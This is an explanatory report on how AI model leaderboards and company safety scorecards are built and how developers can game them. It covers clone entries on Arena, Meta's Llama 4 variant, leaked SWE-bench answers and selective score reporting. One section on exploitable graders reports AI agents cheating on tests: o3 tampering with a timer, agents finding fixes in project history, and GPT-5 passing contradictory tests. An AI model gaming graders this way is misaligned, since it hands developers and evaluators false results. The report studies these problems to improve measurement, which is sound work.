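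Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called "You-Rank-We-Rank", which requires developers to rank their own models in advance. The site calculates Bradley–Terry scores as usual, but if a model outscores one that its developer ranked higher, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose a developer enters two clones. If the clone ranked first scores 1,490 and the other scores 1,510, the site cuts the second score to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, both stand. Either way, the developer's best corrected score is that of the clone it ranked first. Because the developer had to choose that clone without knowing which would score higher by chance, on average it gains nothing from entering the second.

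In the simulations, the rule removed nearly all of the advantage from clones, though a few models still rose by up to two places because clones change the competition. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models. A developer that doesn't know which of its models is better can run a small private test to find out, as long as the public score uses new votes.

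The rule has a serious gap because it assumes that all models arrive together, while on Arena they arrive throughout the year. A developer could enter a clone, see how it does, then enter another and list it above the first, repeating this until one gets lucky. Hays and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for later work. One fix might be to forbid developers from listing a new model above an old one unless the votes support it, but that would penalise developers whose new model is better and hasn't yet had time to show it.

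### Correcting the winner's score

Luck also inflates the top score on leaderboards based on fixed tests, an effect known as the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Sikun Xu and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by simulating smaller versions of the same test.

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 programming tasks. The method draws 268 tasks from it at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks all 173 models on that sample. It then compares the winner's score on the sample with its score on all 500 tasks. The sample score is usually higher, because the model won partly because the sampled tasks happened to suit it. The method averages the difference over 5,000 such samples, scales it down because chance matters less in a test of 500 tasks than in one of 268, and subtracts the result from the published top score.

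In a snapshot from February 2026, two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop was larger than seven of the 13 increases in the test's top score during 2025. The samples also did not resolve which of 13 models led. Across 14 tests, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test of only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing the winner on half of a test's tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so it can't detect a developer that tested 27 variants and published one, or one that trained its model on the test.

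### Training on the test

The difficulty of reaching first place by training on a test depends on how the test combines its task scores. Gordienko and colleagues compared four rules for combining scores on two test suites. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks and covered 4,507 models, while MMLU has 57 school and professional subjects and covered 22 models. The table shows how much of each suite the typical model would have to train on to reach first place.

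| How the suite combines its tasks | Share of BIG-Bench Hard to train on | Share of MMLU to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54% | 28% |
| Median score | 50% | 40% |
| Majority of tasks, model against model | 50% | 51% |
| Average win rate against other models | 92% | 78% |

An average score is easy to inflate because a large gain on one task can raise it substantially. Suppose a leader scores 80% on nine tasks and 30% on a tenth, for an average of 75%, while a rival scores 75% on the nine and 30% on the tenth, for an average of 70.5%. If the rival trains on the tenth task alone and gets 100%, its average rises to 77.5% and it takes the lead. The leader still scores higher on nine of the ten tasks, so it stays ahead by win rate. To lead by win rate, the rival would have had to train on five of those nine tasks instead.

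Win rates have a smaller advantage over the average score for models already close to first place, whose developers are the most likely to cheat, than for the typical model. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of the models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the average score, compared with about 0.5% under win rates. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under the average score and one under win rates, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

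Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. Real cheating is less effective, so the true shares would be higher under every rule. Both suites are several years old, and the results depend on how far apart the models' scores are, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer tests. The order of the rules is more likely to hold, since win rate was the hardest to game on both suites.

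### No rule resists every attack

Ranking models by win rate makes it hard for developers to gain from training on a test, but it lets them gain from adding models. Unlike an average test score, a model's win rate depends on the other entrants, so a developer can raise it by filling the board with opponents that its model tends to beat. Using Bradley–Terry scores doesn't solve this problem for Arena, because with equal numbers of contests they produce the same order as average win rates.

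Counting which of two models wins on most tasks gives a result for that pair that other models can't affect. But these pairwise results may not produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. This didn't happen at the top of either suite that Gordienko and colleagues studied. Pairwise counting is also easier to game by training on the test than the win rate is.

A 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite suggests that no voting rule is perfect. With three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly under any rule except degenerate ones, such as letting a single voter decide. The theorem doesn't cover how hard the dishonest vote is to work out or how many people it takes, and the simulations show that both vary greatly between rules.

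Stanford's HELM, a collection of tests for language models, first ranked models by win rate because its tests used different scales and averaging them made little sense. In 2025 its new leaderboard for general abilities switched to average scores, partly because win rates depended on which models were included. The switch made the leaderboard harder to distort by adding models but probably easier to distort by training on the tests. Leaderboards that use win rates can limit how many near-identical models each developer enters, and those that use averages have more reason to keep their questions secret.

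## How AI developers have used model leaderboards in practice

In simulations, attackers climb a leaderboard by casting dishonest votes or submitting extra entries. In the best-documented case on the real Arena, Meta climbed by entering a different model from the one it released.

### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, and a model of that name entered Arena in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison copied to his blog, credited the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes the ranked version's answers as expressive and full of emojis, and the released version's as more concise. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable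 Maverick to the board, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Picking the luckiest of Meta's 27 private variants would gain only about seven places if they were all equally good, so luck can't account for a drop of 30. Style is a more likely explanation. In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced, Arena called the ranked version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had called the version experimental, but few people reading a ranking would guess that the model in second place was unavailable to them.

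The released Llama 4 Maverick was better than its 32nd place on Arena suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group tracked at the time, using an index that combines many test results. Arena voters didn't like its answers as much. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but the Arena part of his account matches what Arena had found.

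### What the audit found

Three weeks after Llama 4 came out, Singh and colleagues published their audit, which combined data on about two million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the data came from Arena's own releases, which leave out contests involving unreleased models. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, had promised to publish enough about its methods and model selection for others to reproduce its analysis (LMSYS, 2024), but outsiders could not reproduce it without the missing contests.

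To find the missing models, the auditors collected 5,800 random contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they counted it as that company's. Models are sometimes wrong about their maker, so the counts are approximate. Besides Meta's 27 variants on the main board, the auditors found 16 more from Meta on the image board and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. In its reply, Arena disputed much of the audit but not these counts.

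Changes at the top of the leaderboard had already suggested heavy private testing. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Google could hardly have built a new model in a day, so it must have had several ready.

Developers also get data from Arena, because a company that runs its own model sees every question Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. Private variants bring in more data. When the auditors at Cohere went from one variant to three, their share of questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

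Arena had also stopped showing many models to voters without announcing it. Its code listed 47 retired models, but the auditors counted 205 more that almost never appeared. About 88% of the models with downloadable weights were officially retired or almost never shown, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones. This difference is fairly small, and the secrecy seems more serious.

Retiring a model can distort its score because users' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A model that is good at Russian but left the board in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English. In the auditors' simulation, retiring one of four models halfway through changed the order of all four. But they had given the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one model beating another 90% of the time on one kind of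 question and 20% on another, so we can't infer from the simulation how large the effect is on Arena.

The auditors also ran two experiments. In the first, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In the second, they entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

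In the second experiment, the auditors found that adding more Arena data to the training mixture increased a small model's win rate on ArenaHard by 112%. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came from raising the share of Arena data to 30%. The versions with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, so the extra data didn't help there.

Questions on Arena also recur. Among 197,000 conversations that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A developer that has one month's questions therefore already has some of the questions its models will be tested on the next month.

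### Arena's reply, claim by claim

Arena's *Our response* disputes six of the audit's claims.

Arena objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% for the share of data going to open models, and said the share was 40.9%. The two sides were defining open models differently. The audit's current text gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models, and 38.6% after adding models with downloadable weights. The second figure is about two points below Arena's, so little of the dispute remains.

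Arena said the audit's 100-point boost from private testing came from a simulation in which the auditors simply picked the amount of random variation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. Arena's own simulation gave a boost of about 11 points for a developer testing 50 identical variants on 3,000 votes each. Arena has the better case on the size of the boost, and the audit's current text is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. But 11 points would still have been more than the leader's margin in November 2026.

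**Different scores for identical models.** The auditors found a 17-point gap between two identical models. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped and that the auditors had left them out. The paper's current version includes them, at roughly 21 points either way. With margins that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary noise. That also supports the auditors' argument, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

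**Preferential treatment for big labs.** Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its systems had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Academic labs release fewer models, so their absence from this testing doesn't prove that Arena turned anybody away.

Arena pointed to rules for testing unreleased models that it had published in March 2024, but it also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests that the old rules hadn't made the option clear, and developers who didn't know about it couldn't use it. Private testing was common by April 2025, when Arena had counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside 400 public models.

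In response to the 112% gain on ArenaHard, Arena replied that the benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation wasn't measured by varying how much models trained on Arena questions, so it might not hold for a model that trained on them. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and training a model on conversations rarely teaches it much history or law. A better check would be conversations with people who don't use Arena, but neither side has reported one.

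Arena didn't deny that it shows the best models more often, and said this makes the site more pleasant to use. That is reasonable, but the practice gives developers at the top more data they can use to stay there.

### What Arena changed

Arena began listing retired models publicly in June 2025. In July it started discarding most copies of very common questions, which removed about 10% of votes. It also began giving less weight to pairs of models that are compared often. This corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but not for the outdated mix of questions on which retired models were judged. In September it began marking scores as preliminary after private testing, a stricter rule than the one it first promised, which covered only developers that tested more than ten models at once.

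Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model Arena tested, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. The audit's five recommendations have had less success.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's current rule |
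|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Developers get private results and may withdraw a variant |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with unspecified adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

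Arena has become less open in one respect. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. The current policy promises only "a fraction of the data".

Readers can't correct for a developer's private tests without a record of them. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) gives the example of a disputed lead that would stand if the developer had tried five variants in private but not if it had tried 20. The paper examined 394 leaderboard claims and found no complete log of private variants for any of them.

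### Leaked answers and exploitable graders

Tests with fixed questions are vulnerable because the answers may already be public. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from bugs that people fixed years ago in public software projects, and the fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect training data. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the test, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original fixes, or details of the tasks, from memory, which could inflate their scores. It had also reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and judged that at least 59% had graders that rejected working solutions, so a model could lose points for a valid fix that differed from the original.

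In September 2025, researchers noticed that some agents had found the answers during the test by searching the history of the software projects. The test's copies of the projects still contained later changes, including the fixes. The test's maintainers said that this affected few runs, and they corrected the problem.

An agent can also attack the grader. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks in which it could read the scoring program. It cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks, where it usually couldn't read that program. In one case it was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the timer instead.

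In 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often AI agents cheat on programming tests. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of one set. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated the cheating.

Arena's leaderboard for agents also had an exploitable grader. Until 12 October 2026, one score measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command. Any later command that worked counted as a recovery, so an agent could have "recovered" by listing the files in a folder. An agent that never made a mistake got no credit, the same flaw that Arena had just corrected in its steerability score. Arena now uses an AI model to judge each command and counts failures per command. Nobody has shown that a developer took advantage of the old rule.

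A test can also become less useful without any cheating. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025 after scoring 4,576 models on six tests, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The people who ran it said the tests were becoming obsolete and that keeping the leaderboard open could encourage developers to work on things that no longer mattered.

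### Gaming or ordinary optimisation

Of these cases, Llama 4 is the clearest example of deliberate gaming. Meta built a version to appeal to Arena's voters, advertised its score and released a different version. Training on Arena's questions is harder to judge, because Meta, Google and OpenAI want models that people enjoy using, and Arena is an easy way to learn what people enjoy. Testing ten variants and releasing the one voters prefer is ordinary product development, but it becomes gaming if the developer picks the winner because of a lucky score or never releases it.

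Leaked answers and tampered timers can raise a model's score without anyone deciding to cheat. A company that trains on most of the public web will include old bug fixes without looking for them. An agent trained to pass automated graders may learn to fool them, and METR's findings came from a model that OpenAI hadn't asked to cheat. The company is still responsible if it publishes the score after learning how the model got it.

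To decide whether to believe a score, a reader needs the model's results on questions that its developer had no chance to prepare for. The developer's intent doesn't affect that decision, though it matters when assigning blame.

### The scores developers leave out

Developers can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose two equally good models are compared on the same ten tests, and each scores higher on five. Each developer could announce its model with a table showing only the five tests where it came out ahead.

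Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. That is 10.3% of the more than 52,000 scores there would have been if every developer had reported every result. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had scores for 64% of the possible pairings of model and benchmark in its own set of 14 benchmarks.

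Lin and Lin can't tell why a score is missing. A developer may have hidden a bad result or skipped a test that was too old, too easy or too expensive. Whatever the reason, the gaps make it harder to predict how models will do on other tests, as Lin and Lin found when they deleted results from a nearly complete set of scores in the same pattern that developers leave them out.

The scores that do exist aren't always comparable, because 38 of the 148 benchmarks had unresolved differences in how developers had run them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a case in which changing only the formatting of the questions moved the same model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. After Lin and Lin removed the 38 benchmarks, the correlation between their rankings and results on held-out tests rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for the full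 collection, and from 0.74 to 0.79 for a hand-picked set of ten.

Having outside testers rerun benchmarks makes scores easier to compare, but if both the original and repeated results go into an average, those benchmarks count twice. In Lin and Lin's data, adding outside results for 13 benchmarks raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1%. The overall ranking could shift just because outsiders had chosen to repeat coding tests rather than, say, translation tests.

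Lin and Lin's remedy is to give less weight to a model's reported benchmarks when their descriptions closely resemble one another. With this weighting, the same outside results raised the share only from 33.7% to 35.9%. The remedy makes rankings steadier, but it can't recover a bad score that a developer never published. Discarding most of the published scores didn't help either. Rankings based on the full collection predicted held-back results somewhat better than rankings based on the ten hand-picked benchmarks, though the advantage was no longer statistically clear once the 38 inconsistent benchmarks were removed.

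### Do leaderboard places still predict use?

If developers all chased the same leaderboard, their models might become more alike. Raman and colleagues looked for this in Arena's scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. For each quarter, they measured how each developer's best model did in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, adjusting for the model's overall strength and each category's difficulty.

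Developers' models had no common profile of strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. There would probably have been none if the results were coin tosses, although such streaks are more likely when the same model remains a developer's best for several quarters. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind, with each additional ten points behind the leader in a category associated with about five points of extra improvement at the next release.

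Raman and colleagues' results are good evidence against the fear that Arena is making every model the same, but much weaker evidence against gaming. A model that flatters its users or fills its answers with emojis would probably gain in all eight categories. Raman and colleagues subtract each developer's overall strength before comparing categories, which removes the gain that would reveal this kind of gaming.

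Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in leaderboard scores between first and 10th place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and 50th by 66%, so luck or gaming now changes the rankings more easily.

Raman and colleagues compared rankings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies, to see whether rankings still match what people use. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text in the matched data. So high scores go with heavy use, but 150 points is a wide range. The leader would beat a model at the bottom of it about 70% of the time, and in early 2026 the top 20 models spanned little more than a third of it.

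Customers also spread their use more widely across models. Raman and colleagues measured this with an "effective number" of models, which is four if four models have equal shares but about two if one has 70% and the others 10% each. This number grew by a factor of 2.4 between January 2025 and August 2026. Someone choosing among nearly tied models may care more about price, speed or how well a model writes code than about whether it ranks third or eighth.

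The OpenRouter data can't show that Arena influences anyone's choice of model, since good models would attract both votes and customers anyway. The data also cover only one part of the market, and some of the traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically. Raman and colleagues don't report how well exact rank predicts use within the leading group, which a developer competing for first place would want to know.

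## How company safety scorecards are built and where they can be gamed

Readers can check a model's leaderboard rank by asking the model new questions, but they can check a company's safety grade only by going back to the documents the graders read, many of which the company wrote.

### From 37 indicators to one grade

To compile the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute chooses indicators and companies, collects evidence and has experts grade it. An indicator is one item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: ten in Information Sharing, nine in Current Harms (how models behave and what damage they have done), six in Risk Assessment, and four each in Safety Frameworks, Governance & Accountability, and Existential Safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans).

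The institute chose the nine companies partly from Arena's leaderboard of 11 April 2026, so a company that does well on Arena is more likely to have its safety graded. Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered for the previous edition.

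Seven reviewers (six academics and the head of a campaign group) then graded the domains they knew about. The indicators had no fixed weights, so a reviewer could base a domain grade on two of them and ignore the rest. Each letter grade converts to a number, such as 4.3 for an A+, 2.0 for a C, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

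Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator in a domain with few indicators can matter more than one in a domain with many. Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall score, while the three indicators on a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities would make up only a twelfth.

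### Why Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud

Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, but their published domain letters point the other way.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F (0) | F (0) |
| Current Harms | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) |
| Safety Frameworks | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance & Accountability | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
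| Information Sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Average of the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Published overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are better in the sixth, yet it ranks lower overall. This may not be a mistake, because the scorecard gives a number only for the overall result, and the domain letters seem to be rounded down from unpublished numbers. Anthropic's overall 2.66, for example, appears as a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). All nine companies' overall scores are higher than the average of their domain letters, by 0.06 to 0.31 points, as one would expect from rounding down.

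An F can therefore stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. If four reviewers gave a company F, F, D and C-, the average would be 0.68 and the scorecard would show an F. On this reading, Z.ai's letter grades are compatible with an overall score between 0.57 and about 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's with one between 0.68 and about 1.12. Both companies' published scores fall within these ranges.

The order of the two companies still means very little. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one changed a company's F to a D-, the domain average would rise by 0.1 and the overall score by 0.017, which is more than the gap between them. The institute could show readers such near-ties by publishing how far its reviewers disagreed, as Arena does with its margins of error.

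### Where a company could push its grade up

The most direct way to game the Index would be to submit false evidence. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful". One indicator covers the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The reviewers' notes describe Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own survey answer, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as in progress. Anthropic may have done more than the other two, or it may have described the same amount of work more generously. Nobody has shown that any company gave a false answer.

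A company can also choose what to disclose. The institute avoids indicators on which companies say little, and gives spending on security for model weights as an example. So if every developer keeps a practice secret, none of them loses marks for it. The institute may not have needed to leave out weight security, because the Foundation Model Transparency Index included a similar question in 2025, and eight of its 13 companies described how they prevent theft of their weights.

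Ignoring the survey probably lowers a company's score, though less automatically than when Leapfrog gave the lowest score to hospitals that didn't respond. The reviewers see less evidence about the company, and answering the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Four others record whether the company has submitted a report to the G7 countries and whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, the Seoul commitments, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it is safe.

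Signing commitments is easy, and the reviewers don't seem to have given companies much credit for it. Mistral signed the European code and the Seoul commitments but never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. It got a D- for Information Sharing, while Alibaba Cloud, which satisfied none of the five indicators, got a D. A formula that counted signatures would have ranked Mistral above Alibaba Cloud.

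Two of these indicators reward cooperation with the institute. Survey answers give reviewers evidence they couldn't get elsewhere, but the other indicators capture that benefit, and filling in a form doesn't make a company safer. The superintelligence statement is harder to defend as a measure. The reviewers' notes don't mention that the institute organised it, and a careful company might think a ban is the wrong policy. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's did.

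Z.ai also answered the survey and signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba Cloud did none of these things. Both companies' Information Sharing scores are between 1.0 and 1.3 if the letter grades are rounded down, so these three indicators can't have made a large difference. But a difference of 0.2 in that domain would change the overall score by 0.03, three times the gap between the two companies. Z.ai may owe its fifth place to cooperating with the institute, but this can't be checked because the grades are confidential.

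Developers can game some indicators. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are results on public safety tests, and a developer could train a model on similar questions. The institute calls these results a floor, and one reviewer said that passing the tests shows only "basic functionality". Two indicators added this year, on safety incidents and military use, are based on what companies have done, so they are harder to improve through training.

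The reviewers seem more likely to share the institute's outlook than to be captured by the companies, since the institute picked them partly for having no conflicts of interest. One indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgements. Such a bias might favour companies whose leaders talk a lot about extreme risks, but there is little sign of this in the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI, which say more about such risks than most, got only a D+ for Existential Safety.

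### The weakened promises to pause

Several companies once promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous to handle safely. The reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own but now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

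The usual argument for such conditions is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one takes the lead. The panel responds that if every company's promise depends on the others, each can point to a competitor and none will stop. Both arguments have some force, but a conditional promise is less informative to scorecard readers, who can't predict much about what the company will do until they know what its competitors are doing.

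The overall grades changed little after the retreat. Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and Meta rose from D to D+. Other improvements may have offset the weaker promises, or the reviewers may not have given the promises much weight.

A grade for a promise also goes out of date when the promise changes. Stelling and colleagues, who rate the frameworks for SaferAI, gave Anthropic the top score for its May 2025 version. Anthropic released a new version in February 2026, after they had finished their ratings. They also report that xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what its models should be able to do, and that xAI removed those limits from the final version in August 2025. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability.

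### Who scores, and whether companies can reply

Three other scorecards cover some of the same companies. Zach Stein-Perlman produced one of them, AI Lab Watch, by himself, scoring companies on the steps he thought they should take to prevent catastrophes.

| Scorecard | Who scores | Evidence | Can companies reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents, safety tests, news and a company survey | They can answer the survey before grading and send corrections after publication |
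| SaferAI's ratings | Two researchers, with two more checking | Published safety frameworks only | The method includes no such step, but SaferAI rescored frameworks that changed during its work |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Two team members for every indicator | Companies' own reports, or public information | They see draft scores and can contest them |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | Public information | Anyone could send corrections |

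SaferAI's scoring is the easiest to check because Stelling and colleagues published their weights, along with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% with four dimensions of risk management weighted equally, but Google DeepMind would lead if risk analysis and evaluation were left out. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since Meta's framework is more explicit and Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

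When the weights are published, companies also know exactly what to write. In Ederer and colleagues' theory, people who are uncertain about the weights spread their effort. The AI Safety Index benefits from this uncertainty because companies can't know which documents its reviewers will care about.

SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. It helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third of 12 with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Expert help may well have improved the framework. But the rating covers only what the document says, so help from the rater can raise the score whether or not it changes anything inside the company.

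SaferAI's early ratings can't be compared directly with its current ones. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a scale on which a company needed more than 4 out of 5 to count as strong, and the first round drew on all of a company's public documents. The July 2025 ratings, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), used percentages and looked only at frameworks. The headline doesn't mention that Stelling and colleagues borrowed their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, or that they say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

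Agreement between the scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The AI Safety Index takes its Safety Frameworks indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers do the grading. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. Stein-Perlman worked on AI Lab Watch without funding or affiliation, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. He had no client who could pressure him, but also nobody to take over. The site was last updated in September 2025, so the institute's staff had to add more recent research themselves.

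### Three editions of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record, and its average score has gone up and then down.

| Edition | Companies | Who wrote up the evidence | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index's team | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
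| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 revised, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise to 58. The main change was that companies could now publish new information in their reports to the index. Each company did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues.

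The fall to 41 is much harder to interpret, because the indicators, the companies and the source of the evidence all changed together. The team also raised the standard. A company could once earn a point by saying its model did "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Comparing only the six companies present in all three editions removes the change in companies. All six scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025.

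Facts that companies once disclosed but later withheld are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A year later, neither company answered the same question about its newer models. They hadn't withdrawn the old facts, but they had become less open about their current products.

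Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high as those that leave it to the scorecard's team. This could be because more open companies are more willing to take part. To test that explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a model's terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six, and the others averaged 3.5. This much smaller gap suggests that writing the report accounts for a good part of the difference in overall scores.

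The right of reply also raises scores. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified or corrected about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of that rise probably reflects real corrections, because the team does miss information. When an AI agent searched for information on the six companies that hadn't written reports, it found more than the team had on an average of 13 indicators per company, before the team judged which findings were relevant. Some of the rise may also come from persistent companies persuading the scorers. Either way, a company with no staff to spare for replying will look more secretive than it is.

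One rule lets a company earn a point for information it lacks if it names the firm that has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data, even though no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model. The rule is fair to companies that can't see what their customers do, but it means that a high score doesn't always show that a company disclosed what readers wanted to know.

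### Did the scorecards change anything?

The transparency index has changed what some companies disclose. In 2024, companies published facts that the 2023 team hadn't been able to find, and several set up internal procedures for answering the index. In 2025, IBM reported that its Granite model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final training run. Almost every IBM answer follows the format of the examples that the index's team supplied. In a safety test, matching the examples this way would look like training on the answers, but the index is meant to encourage disclosure, and IBM's answers provided it.

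There is much less evidence that practice improved. The eight companies that described their security for model weights may have had the same security all along. Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the new descriptions. They contrast these with an earlier review in which 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024, though the two groups of companies differ.

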